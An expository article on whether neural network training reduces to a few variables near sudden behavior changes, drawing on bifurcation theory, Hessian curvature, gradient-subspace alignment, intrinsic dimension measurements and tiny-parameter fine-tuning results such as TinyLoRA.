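# Low-dimensional structure in neural network training, and whether it lets sudden changes in AI behavior be modeled with a few variables

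## Training as a dynamical system, and when such a system reduces to a few variables

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them to lower a measure of error. Large language models have billions or trillions of weights, yet their behavior sometimes changes abruptly. A network that has made no progress on a task for thousands of training steps may learn it within a few hundred more. A chatbot fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples may start to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Can an equation in one or two variables describe such a change?

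Some very large physical systems can be reduced to a few variables. Above a certain airspeed, an aircraft wing begins to oscillate by itself, which engineers call flutter. A computer model of the wing has many variables, but near the onset of flutter one oscillation neither grows nor decays appreciably, while all the others die out fast. Chen, Song and Yang (2026), in *RG-Based Local Hopf Reduction and Slow-Manifold Reconstruction for Nonlinear Aeroelastic Systems*, derive one equation for that oscillation, dC/dt = σC + γC|C|². Here C is a complex number that represents the oscillation's size and phase, the real part of σ determines where flutter starts, and the real part of γ determines whether it starts gently or with a jump. They also found that replacing the true oscillation, in which air and structure move together, with a vibration of the undamped structure alone can give qualitatively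 wrong predictions about how the onset depends on the design, even when the two have very similar shapes.

London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed sideways under the crowd when it opened in 2000, is a less clear-cut example. In *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge*, Abdulrehem and Ott (2008) started from a model with N + 2 variables: a stepping phase for each of N walkers, and the position and velocity of the bridge. In the limit of a large crowd, and for a convenient bell-shaped distribution of stepping frequencies, they reduced it to four real variables, two for the bridge and two for the degree to which the walkers step in unison. The reduced model predicts swaying above 73 walkers, whereas *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) puts the real threshold at about 165. This discrepancy alone doesn't refute the model,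 because the predicted number is inversely proportional to a coupling constant that Abdulrehem and Ott knew only to an order of magnitude. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* later raised a more serious objection, rejecting synchronized stepping as the cause. If it is right, the reduced model inherited this mistake from the original model, and even a mathematically exact reduction would not have removed it.

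Researchers have also begun to apply few-variable descriptions to language models. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) derives a formula for the point at which a model's predicted output tips from one continuation to a competing one, and compares the formula with models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues more broadly for a "learning mechanics", a theory of training in terms of coarse aggregate statistics. But a few-variable model of a sudden change needs statistics that obey equations of their own, which is a stronger requirement than being predictable.

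### Weights, loss and curvature

Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the loss, the number that training lowers. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)).

The constant η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data, so the steps are noisy.

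The Hessian describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, as in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). The few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the steep subspace. The directions perpendicular to this subspace form the bulk, and most of them have curvature near zero.

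Near a minimum of the loss, curvature determines how quickly gradient descent converges in each direction. Each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.01, a displacement halves at every step if the curvature is 50, but takes about 100,000 steps to shrink by a comparable share if the curvature is 0.001. At curvature 200 the factor is −1, so the weights oscillate without settling, and above 200 the oscillations grow. This threshold is 2/η, and the edge of stability is the regime in which the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, hovers near it. For adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, the relevant curvature is that of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian.

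The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a perturbation-based proxy for sharpness in large models. The proxy tracked the true value in Pythia-14m, a language model small enough to compute both. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the overall distribution of eigenvalues for an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, using ten iterations of an approximation method. These are advances, but reducing training to a few variables depends on a handful of individual eigenvalues and their distance from the next ones, which a coarse distribution does not show clearly.

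### Two systems that share the same weights

A dynamical system consists of a state, a rule for how the state changes over time, and control parameters set from outside the system. AI research involves two such systems, and discussions of sudden change often confuse them.

In training, the state is the weights, the rule is the optimizer's step, and the controls include the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and the mixture of data. In a running model with feedback, the state is the activations, the internal numbers that the network computes. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, so they are controls. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, write this second system as h(t+1) = f(h(t), θ), where h is the state of a recurrent network (one that feeds its activations back into itself at each time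 step) and θ is its weights.

A language model can also form such a loop. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) gives a model a fixed prompt followed by a vector. The model then predicts the next token (tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes), and the average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, becomes the input vector for the next step. In the model Jones studies most closely, the state is a list of 896 numbers. The controls are the temperature, which sets how strongly the most likely token dominates, and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector that Jones adds to the model's activations. Ordinary chat is a different system because its context grows with every token.

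Much of the confusion between the two systems arises because they interact. Training changes the weights slowly, which can carry the running network across a threshold of its own. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained one recurrent network to imitate another and saw the loss drop sharply near the point where a single resting state of the trained network split into several. The split happened in the network's activations, with the weights as the control parameter. We therefore cannot tell from a sudden fall in loss alone which of the two systems has crossed a threshold, or whether either has. When a model's behavior changes abruptly as someone increases the strength of a steering vector with the weights frozen, training dynamics cannot explain the change.

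### Bifurcations and the center manifold theorem

Most systems of interest settle into attractors, which can be resting states, repeating cycles or something more complicated. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modeling, defines a bifurcation as a topological change in the attractors, or in the sets of starting points that lead to them, when a control parameter passes a critical value.

A small disturbance of a resting state splits into modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate. As long as no rate is zero, a slight change in the control parameters moves the resting state slightly and leaves the behavior near it qualitatively the same. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, derives this from two standard theorems and concludes that a local bifurcation requires some mode's rate to reach zero. This mode is called the critical mode. In continuous time, the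 real part of its eigenvalue reaches zero. In discrete time, each step multiplies the mode by a factor, which reaches absolute value one at the bifurcation, either at +1, at −1 or as part of a complex pair.

The center manifold theorem, stated exactly in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Centre manifold*, applies to a smooth system with n variables and a resting state at which k eigenvalues have real part zero. Under the theorem, a smooth k-dimensional surface, the center manifold, passes through the resting state and is tangent there to the modes belonging to those k eigenvalues. A trajectory that starts on the surface stays on it for as long as it remains near the resting state. By a companion result, the reduction principle, the full system near the resting state behaves, up to a continuous change of coordinates, like the equation on the center manifold together with a separate linear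 equation for the remaining modes, which decay or grow exponentially. If the remaining modes all decay, the long-run behavior near the threshold depends on only k variables, however large n is.

Crawford derives the normal form by restricting the system to its center manifold, changing coordinates to remove as many nonlinear terms as possible, and then restoring the dependence on the control parameter. The coefficients of the normal form differ between systems, but how the eigenvalues reach the stability boundary, together with any symmetry, determines its structure.

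The table lists the standard cases, where m is the control parameter and the threshold is at m = 0. The discrete-time entries follow Hazelden and Shea-Brown, and the continuous Hopf equations follow the University of Oxford's *Normal Form Transformations for Hopf Bifurcations*. In the last row, r is the distance from the resting state and φ is the angle around it.

| Bifurcation | Continuous time | Discrete time | What an observer sees |
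|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node, or fold | dx/dt = m − x² | x → x + m − x² | As m falls through zero, a stable state meets an unstable one, both vanish, and the system leaves for somewhere else. |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = mx − x² | x → (1 + m)x − x² | Two states pass through each other and exchange stability. |
| Pitchfork | dx/dt = mx − x³ | x → (1 + m)x − x³ | A symmetric state becomes unstable and the system settles into one of two mirror-image states. |
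| Flip, or period-doubling | none | x → −(1 + m)x + x³ | The system starts to alternate between two values. |
| Hopf (Neimark–Sacker in discrete time) | dr/dt = mr − ar³, dφ/dt = ω − br² | r → (1 + m)r − r³, φ → φ + ω | A resting state gives way to a sustained oscillation. |

*Position* notes that a bifurcation's normal form has the fewest variables that can produce that bifurcation. A fold needs one variable, and a Hopf bifurcation needs two.

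Only some of these changes are sudden. With the signs in the table, the pitchfork, flip and Hopf bifurcations begin with an arbitrarily small departure from the old state, which grows as the square root of m. This growth is steepest at the start, so a researcher who saves a model only every few thousand steps could mistake it for a jump. If the sign of the cubic term is reversed, the small new states are unstable, and once the old state loses its stability the system has no stable state nearby. Engineers fear this subcritical case most because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the oscillation can start at large amplitude, and even below the nominal flutter speed. The fold produces a true jump, often after a delay, because just past the threshold the system stays near where the stable state used to be for about π/√|m| time units, or 31 units when m = −0.01.

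A pitchfork bifurcation requires an exact mirror symmetry between x and −x. Crawford shows that a small perturbation that breaks this symmetry generally replaces the pitchfork with folds, or with a smooth branch and a fold beside it. Networks do have exact symmetries (swapping two hidden units together with their connections does not change the output), but a measure of behavior need not have any of them.

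The flip and Hopf rows bear directly on training. The condition for a flip is met when the curvature λ reaches 2/η, because the factor 1 − ηλ is then −1. Jones cites exactly solvable models of deep networks in which gradient descent with a fixed step first bifurcates at the edge of stability, then goes through repeated period-doubling into chaos. A Hopf bifurcation cannot occur in gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, because the Hessian is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues.

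### A reduction worked through

A system with two variables is enough to show the method and where it breaks:

dx/dt = mx − xy

dy/dt = −y + x²

The point x = y = 0 is a resting state for every m. Close to it, x grows at rate m and y decays at rate 1. When m is near zero, x is the critical mode and y is the fast one. Whatever value y starts with, it moves toward x² within about one time unit, and x hardly changes in that time. Substituting y = x² into the first equation leaves

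dx/dt = mx − x³,

which is the pitchfork. The reduced equation has closure: the future of x depends only on x and the control, and y has dropped out.

When m = 0.04, disturbances of x = 0 grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 25 time units (1/0.04), while y settles in about 1 time unit. The new resting states are x = +0.2 and x = −0.2. These values are also exact for the full system, where the new resting states must satisfy y = m and y = x². The reduced equation's timing is only approximate. Near x = 0.2 it gives a rate of return of 0.080, while the full pair gives 0.088, because y lags slightly behind a moving x. Crawford analyzes a closely related system at its threshold and finds that the center manifold is y = x² + 2x⁴ plus smaller terms. At x = 0.2 the second term is 8% of the first.

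The approximation gets worse as m rises. At m = 0.25, the reduced equation still gives the correct resting states, ±0.5, but x approaches them without overshooting. In the full system, x and y overshoot as they spiral in, which no smooth one-variable equation of this kind can reproduce. The behavior changes at m = 1/8, where the two rates of decay around the new states become equal, leaving no fast variable to eliminate.

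Someone who recorded only y would infer a different type of bifurcation. Once y has settled onto x², it obeys dy/dt ≈ 2my − 2y², which is the transcritical form up to scale. The two mirror-image states have the same value of y, which hides the symmetry. The choice of measured quantity can thus change which normal form appears to fit the same system.

### What the reduction needs

The theorem starts from a reference state, a point where the system would stay if nothing disturbed it (or a repeating cycle, which can be treated as a resting point of the map from one round to the next). A large model in training may have no such point nearby. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* found extremely large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-weight model, meaning that the loss on the test text curves steeply downward in some directions. The paper treats this result as indicative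 only, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data and the measured loss may differ from the one that training lowered. Still, if engineers stop training when the budget runs out, there is no particular reason to expect the network to have reached a resting state.

For the system to reduce to a few variables, it must have few critical modes near the reference state, and a spectral gap must separate them from the rest. The theorem does not limit the number of critical modes, so with a million eigenvalues at zero it still holds but gives an equation in a million variables. It also does not guarantee that the reduction works over a useful range of the control. Crawford states that a suitable neighborhood exists but that its size is generally unknown. The width of the gap is a practical guide. In the worked example, the reduction gave good answers when growth was 25 times slower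 than the decay of y, but not when it was 4 times slower. Having few critical modes, separated by a gap, is probably the hardest condition for neural networks to meet, because the bulk consists largely of directions that barely decay and are therefore close to critical.

Smoothness is less of a worry, because Jones's loop is smooth for ordinary dense models. But in a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, the map can jump wherever the routing changes.

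The standard proof also treats the control parameter as constant, by adding it to the system as one more variable whose rate of change is zero. Real training schedules raise and lower the learning rate. If the control parameter drifts slowly, the reduction can still hold, but the visible change comes late. Suppose m in the worked example rises steadily from −0.04. A small disturbance of x shrinks until m reaches zero, then grows, returning to its original size only at m = +0.04. If there is no noise in the system, an observer would place the threshold well past its true position.

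Noise must be weak compared with the forces that hold the system in place, and those forces are very weak near a threshold. The equation dx/dt = mx − x³ describes a ball rolling in a landscape that, when m = 0.04, has valleys at x = +0.2 and x = −0.2, separated by a ridge only m²/4 = 0.0004 high. If the ball receives random kicks whose variance per unit time is well below twice the ridge height, it stays in one valley for a long time. Stronger kicks carry it back and forth, and the sharp transition blurs into a gradual broadening of the ball's range of positions. Mini-batch training is noisy by design, so the noise along the critical mode needs to be measured before the equation is applied.

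### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Papers on neural networks use "low-dimensional" for at least three measurements. The first concerns gradients, which during much of training lie mostly in the steep subspace, which has only a few dimensions. The second concerns trainable parameters. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates, in a randomly chosen slice of weight space, needed for training to reach a set share of full performance, usually 90%. For some tasks, it is a tiny fraction of the number of weights. The third concerns behavior directions, which are vectors in a model's activations that researchers can use to read off or change a trait such as refusal.

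Gradient alignment describes where training steps point, intrinsic dimension describes how many degrees of freedom a task requires, and a behavior direction describes the model as it runs. The center manifold theorem depends on the number of critical modes, which none of these three quantities measures directly. A system could score low on all three and have no critical modes or many.

Whether they are still good evidence for a few-variable model is disputed. The disagreement is about which directions a reduction must keep, whether a quantity that tracks behavior also determines how that quantity changes, and whether the sudden shifts people observe are bifurcations at all.

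On one view, a few modes govern training, and the separate measurements of low dimension all reflect this. If so, a normal form is the natural description of a sudden change, and what remains is to find the right coordinates and estimate the coefficients.

Critics reply that the low dimension researchers measure is not the kind that would let a few variables describe training, or that it is an artifact of the measurement method. Most of the gradient may lie along steep directions of the loss that contribute little to learning. A network's position along some direction may also predict a trait without determining how that position will change as training continues.

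The third view is that a reduction is sound only if someone has derived it and tested it for the specific system. Hazelden and Shea-Brown derive one for recurrent networks. They recommend using diagnostics to check when the approximation holds, and they warn against assuming that every jump in the loss is an isolated classical bifurcation.

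## The case from the weights: aligned gradients and tasks learned with few parameters

The view that a few modes govern training draws on two kinds of experiment with weights, both dating from 2018. Researchers either track the gradient's direction while a network trains normally, or let only a few parameters change and test whether the network still learns.

### Where the gradient points

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, built on an observation by Levent Sagun and colleagues. When a network learns to sort examples into k classes, its Hessian develops about k large positive eigenvalues and a great many small ones. Gur-Ari and colleagues took the top k eigenvectors as the steep subspace and split the gradient g into a part inside it, g_top, and a part in the bulk. Their measure of alignment is

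f = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²,

where the bars denote length. For a random direction in a network with ten classes and 90,000 weights, f would be about 0.0001.

Because f is a ratio of squared lengths, it is the share of the immediate improvement in loss that comes from the steep directions. With a small learning rate η, a full gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², and a step along g_top alone lowers it by about η‖g_top‖².

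They measured f in three networks. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained the other two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One was a simple convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, and the other was ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network. In all three, f started small and rose close to 1 early in training. Gur-Ari and colleagues computed the gradient over the whole training set, so the result applies to the average direction of descent, not to the noisy mini-batch steps the optimizer took.

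Finding the top eigenvectors is expensive. For a wider range of cases they used a cheaper stand-in, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient:

overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖).

Multiplying g by H scales each component in proportion to its curvature, so the components in flat directions nearly vanish. If g lies mostly along steep directions of similar curvature, Hg points almost the same way as g and the overlap is close to 1. The overlap, averaged over the last 1,000 training steps, ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It was lowest for networks that had to memorize random labels. Ordinary MNIST runs gave 0.96 or 0.97, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam gave 0.89. The highest value came from fitting a noisy sine curve, a task with no classes.

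For comparison, the paper estimates the overlap for a vector that lies in the steep subspace but has no preferred direction there. If the vector's components have equal size and random sign, the overlap is Σλ / √(kΣλ²), where the sums run over the k large eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues rise in equal steps, the overlap approaches √(3/4), or about 0.87, as k grows. The measured values are roughly what a gradient confined to the steep subspace would give.

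A high overlap doesn't prove confinement, because any eigenvector with positive curvature has an overlap of exactly 1, even one in the bulk. But if the bulk were flat, the overlap could not exceed √f, so an overlap of 0.86 would imply that f is at least 0.74, and 0.96 would imply at least 0.92. Together with the direct measurements of f, this is good evidence that the alignment is real in these networks.

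The steep subspace also persists. Gur-Ari and colleagues compared the subspace of the top ten eigenvectors at one training step with the same subspace at later steps. After roughly the first 100 steps, the later subspace still overlapped substantially with the earlier one, even over long intervals. The subspace of the next ten eigenvectors soon lost its overlap with the earlier version. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the top subspace, so the subspace is more stable than any one direction in it.

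Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from alignment and persistence that "learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace", though their title states this without the "may". Their argument covers one small step at a time, and they warned that stepping only along g_top could change the curvature or make the subspace move. Later papers dispute the inference, and *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports that training stalls when only the steep part of the gradient remains.

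### Why the dimension matches the number of classes

A toy model in the same paper shows how a large network can have so few steep directions. There are two classes, and all the examples of a class sit at a single point, μ₁ or μ₂, in a space of d dimensions. The model has one weight vector per class, θ₁ and θ₂, and scores an example by multiplying it with each vector. A standard function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The loss then depends on the 2d weights only through two numbers, the margins by which the correct class wins:

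s₁ = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and s₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂.

Any change in the weights that doesn't change either margin doesn't change the loss. When μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular, the Hessian has two positive eigenvalues and 2d − 2 zero eigenvalues, and the gradient lies entirely in the two-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, for any d.

In simulations with 1,000-dimensional inputs, a little random spread within each class gave the bulk small nonzero curvatures, but the gradient still moved into the steep subspace. With k > 2 classes, symmetry leaves k(k − 1) curved directions, or 90 for ten classes, and k of them come to dominate during training. Gur-Ari and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not a definitive explanation. Its weights keep growing with the logarithm of training time while even the steep curvatures fall toward zero, so this very simple system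 lacks the resting state that the center manifold theorem requires.

In real networks, the number of steep directions (those with large eigenvalues) tracks the number of distinct labels. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabeled the MNIST digits as odd or even, they found two large eigenvalues, although the images still formed ten clusters. When they shuffled the ten original labels at random, they found ten large eigenvalues.

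Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, identify the subspace more exactly. They average the gradient over the examples of each class and subtract the overall average. For C classes this gives C vectors, which span at most C − 1 dimensions because their sum, weighted by class size, is zero. In two small image classifiers with ten classes, this nine-dimensional span matched that of the top nine Hessian eigenvectors almost perfectly. It is not yet known why the class averages align with the directions in which the loss curves most.

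Liao and Kyrillidis also found a flaw in the usual test of persistence. If the learning rate is small, the weights hardly move between measurements, so any subspace looks stable. They instead divided the change in the subspace by the distance the weights had traveled. By this measure, the nine-dimensional subspace was still stable in the same two classifiers, but smaller and larger subspaces were less stable. In a third classifier, a convolutional network with batch normalization (which rescales the activations within each mini-batch), the subspace was not stable, although the older test still gave a value near 1. The gap between large and small eigenvalues had also disappeared in this network. Their theory links the gap to stability because, under gradient flow, small curvature in the bulk limits how fast the subspace can turn. A persistent steep subspace therefore seems to depend on a spectral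 gap that some ordinary networks lack.

The class-counting rule's implications for language models are less clear. Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per token in the vocabulary. Pythia-70M, a small public language model, has 50,304 tokens, so the rule taken literally implies a steep subspace of about 50,000 dimensions. But token frequencies are very uneven, so the number of directions that stand out could be much smaller. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) examined a language model with 120 million weights, one matrix at a time. The leading gradient directions covered the leading Hessian directions well on one side of each matrix and only partly on the other. Alignment thus extends beyond image classifiers, but this doesn't show that a language model has only a handful of steep directions.

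*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) finds that when networks are trained to satisfy physical equations, their gradients often concentrate in a few Hessian eigenvectors, but not necessarily those with the largest eigenvalues. The number of eigenvectors needed also rises and falls during training. These results support the few-modes view in another setting, but they make it harder to choose the variables.

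### Which movements change the output

Gradient alignment does not show which movements of the weights affect what the network does. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) saves the weights at many points in a run and decomposes the changes between them into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much movement each contains. Honarvar then calculates how much the movement along each direction changed the output. The paper calls these directions modes, but they summarize where the weights went in one run and do not each have a rate of growth or decay, as the modes of bifurcation theory do.

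The strongest test used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in a sequence and output the token that followed it. Honarvar trained the network once, found the direction with the largest effect on the output, and then retrained from the same starting weights while blocking movement along that direction. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on unseen sequences was 29.8%, compared with 95.7% without blocking. Blocking directions with similar amounts of movement but less effect on the output left accuracy at 86–89%. Blocking scrambled versions of the leading directions, which kept their length but changed which weights moved together, left it at about 96%.

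So a single direction can be essential to learning a task within a given number of steps, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But Honarvar could identify the direction only after a complete run from the same starting point, and did not test whether other runs depend on the same direction.

Results from Pythia-70M are less encouraging. The leading 20 of the 50 directions obtained from 51 saved checkpoints accounted for about 97% of the variation in how the model's raw token scores had changed since the start of training. But the reconstruction's top-ranked token never matched the trained model's. With more checkpoints and finer numerical steps, a reconstruction from 80 of 100 directions matched the top token 64% of the time. A description in a few variables can therefore capture nearly all the measured change and still get the behavior wrong, because the fit is averaged over all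 50,304 scores and the prediction depends only on the largest.

### How many numbers a task needs

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, took the other approach and restricted training itself. They wrote the network's D weights as

w = w₀ + Pz,

where w₀ is the random starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that start at zero. Only z changes during training. The network keeps its full size, but its weights can move only within a randomly chosen d-dimensional slice of weight space.

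Li and colleagues' toy case has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The loss is zero when the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave a flat, 990-dimensional surface of solutions. A random slice generally meets that surface if their dimensions add up to at least 1,000, just as a random line in ordinary space meets a plane but usually misses another line. The slice therefore needs at least ten dimensions, and when they ran the training, solutions first appeared at d = 10. The problem's intrinsic dimension is 10, the same as the number of constraints.

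Nobody can count the constraints in a real task, so the researchers raised d until training in the slice reached 90% of ordinary training's performance. They chose 90% because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely and sometimes came close to D. Some of their measurements follow.

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
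| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing the video game Pong from pixels | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |

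The fully connected MNIST network's intrinsic dimension of 750 is 0.4% of its number of weights. Across 20 fully connected networks whose number of weights varied by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Li and colleagues concluded that nearly every extra weight adds a dimension to the set of solutions and leaves the difficulty of the task unchanged.

Random labels have no pattern for a network to exploit, and memorizing 50,000 of them raised the intrinsic dimension to 190,000, or 3.8 dimensions per label. The method therefore does not make every task look simple. On ImageNet, the intrinsic dimension was also high, at more than 40% of the number of weights in the network. Low intrinsic dimension depends on the task and the network, so training does not guarantee it.

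These slices contain almost none of the steep subspace. A random slice with 750 of 199,210 dimensions captures on average 0.4% of the squared length of any given direction. Training in the slice works because solutions are so plentiful that almost any slice of sufficient size passes near one. Li and colleagues' finding that a modest number of arbitrary directions is enough is therefore different from Gur-Ari and colleagues' finding of a few special ones.

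*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set of solutions with probability one. If that set is flat, the intrinsic dimension is D minus the set's dimension, as in the toy case. If the set is bounded, the intrinsic dimension is always D, because any smaller slice has some chance of missing it. A practical measurement therefore has to tolerate occasional misses or approximate solutions. The definition depends only on where the solutions are, not on the path training takes to reach them.

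### Pretrained models need fewer

Engineers pretrain large language models on general text, then fine-tune them for particular tasks. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the random-slice method to fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights as w₀. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of full performance at recognizing whether two sentences are paraphrases. That result used a separate scale factor for each layer. Without those factors, the model needed 322.

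Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of each task fell during pretraining, though pretraining never used the tasks' data. Across a range of published models, the larger ones needed fewer coordinates. These models also differed in how they were trained, because training a series that varied only in size would have been too expensive. They interpret the trend as compression, meaning that a model that has already learned more needs less added information to specify a new task.

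The 90% threshold makes the results look somewhat stronger than they are. In the paper's example, a model scores 85% after full fine-tuning, so the target is 76.5%. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, so reaching the target takes only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over chance. Still, the drop from hundreds of millions of weights to a few hundred coordinates is far too large for the threshold to explain.

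### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, February 2026) cut the number of trained parameters much further. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. The model generated its own answers, and training favored those rewarded for matching the correct result. Training only 13 parameters, which occupy 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%.

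Their method extends LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, AB. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and the width of A sets the rank of the change AB. Even at rank one, each adapted matrix needs a full column and a full row of new numbers, about 3 million in total for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

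A later variant, LoRA-XS, exploits directions that W already uses. It factors W into its r strongest input and output directions, holds these fixed, and trains only a small r × r matrix R that recombines them. At rank one this requires a single number per weight matrix, but a large model has hundreds of such matrices. The method of Morris and colleagues, TinyLoRA, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

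W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the factorization of W, the P's are random and frozen, and only the u numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so in the extreme case one number adjusts the whole network. The adapter can therefore have fewer trainable numbers than a rank-one LoRA, but the change to each matrix can still have rank two because the main experiments use r = 2.

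The weights are still a linear function of the v's, so TinyLoRA, like the method of Li and colleagues, confines training to a slice through weight space. But TinyLoRA orients the slice using each matrix's own strongest directions, so its result with 13 parameters doesn't mean that a random 13-dimensional slice would work.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and the paper reports that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per generated answer, while a written solution contains many details that the model has to fit whether or not they matter. This may explain why reinforcement learning needs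 fewer parameters than fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why it needs so few, because the GSM8K runs could supply up to 90,000 bits of reward (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes) and 13 parameters of 16 bits store only 208.

The paper also reports scores on harder benchmarks after training on difficult problems from a separate mathematics set. Scores are percentages, and the last row shows results from ordinary training of all the weights.

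| Trainable numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On the six-benchmark average, training 13 parameters recovers about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovers 87%. But the untrained model's GSM8K score in this comparison is 88.2%, not 76%. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from another team's evaluation, so part of the headline 15-point gain may reflect differences in testing rather than better reasoning. The improvement on harder problems is more convincing, though it also relies on that team's baseline.

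Llama 3 models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics.

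*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) supports this explanation by swapping the openings of two models' answers. Olmo-3-7B solved 41.7% of problems on the first attempt before reinforcement learning and 75.1% after it. The base model solved 77.7% when it continued openings written by the trained model, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued openings written by the base model. In this case, reinforcement learning mostly changed how the model begins its answers. Such a change plausibly needs very few coordinates, because it selects an ability the model already has.

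### Low-rank updates from reinforcement learning

Several 2026 papers examine how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights when more parameters can be trained. A standard measure is effective rank, which counts how many directions share the squared size of a weight change. In the Olmo experiment, LoRA allowed up to 64 directions per matrix, and the effective rank averaged about 1.6 in the matrices examined. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found an average of 2.5 out of a possible 32 in a model that reasons about chess.

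These averages can hide a long tail. Suppose one direction holds 80% of the energy and 63 others share the rest equally. The effective rank by this measure is 1.56, but it takes 49 directions to account for 95% of the energy. Low rank is also a weaker property than having few coordinates, since a rank-one change to a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix takes about 8,000 numbers to specify.

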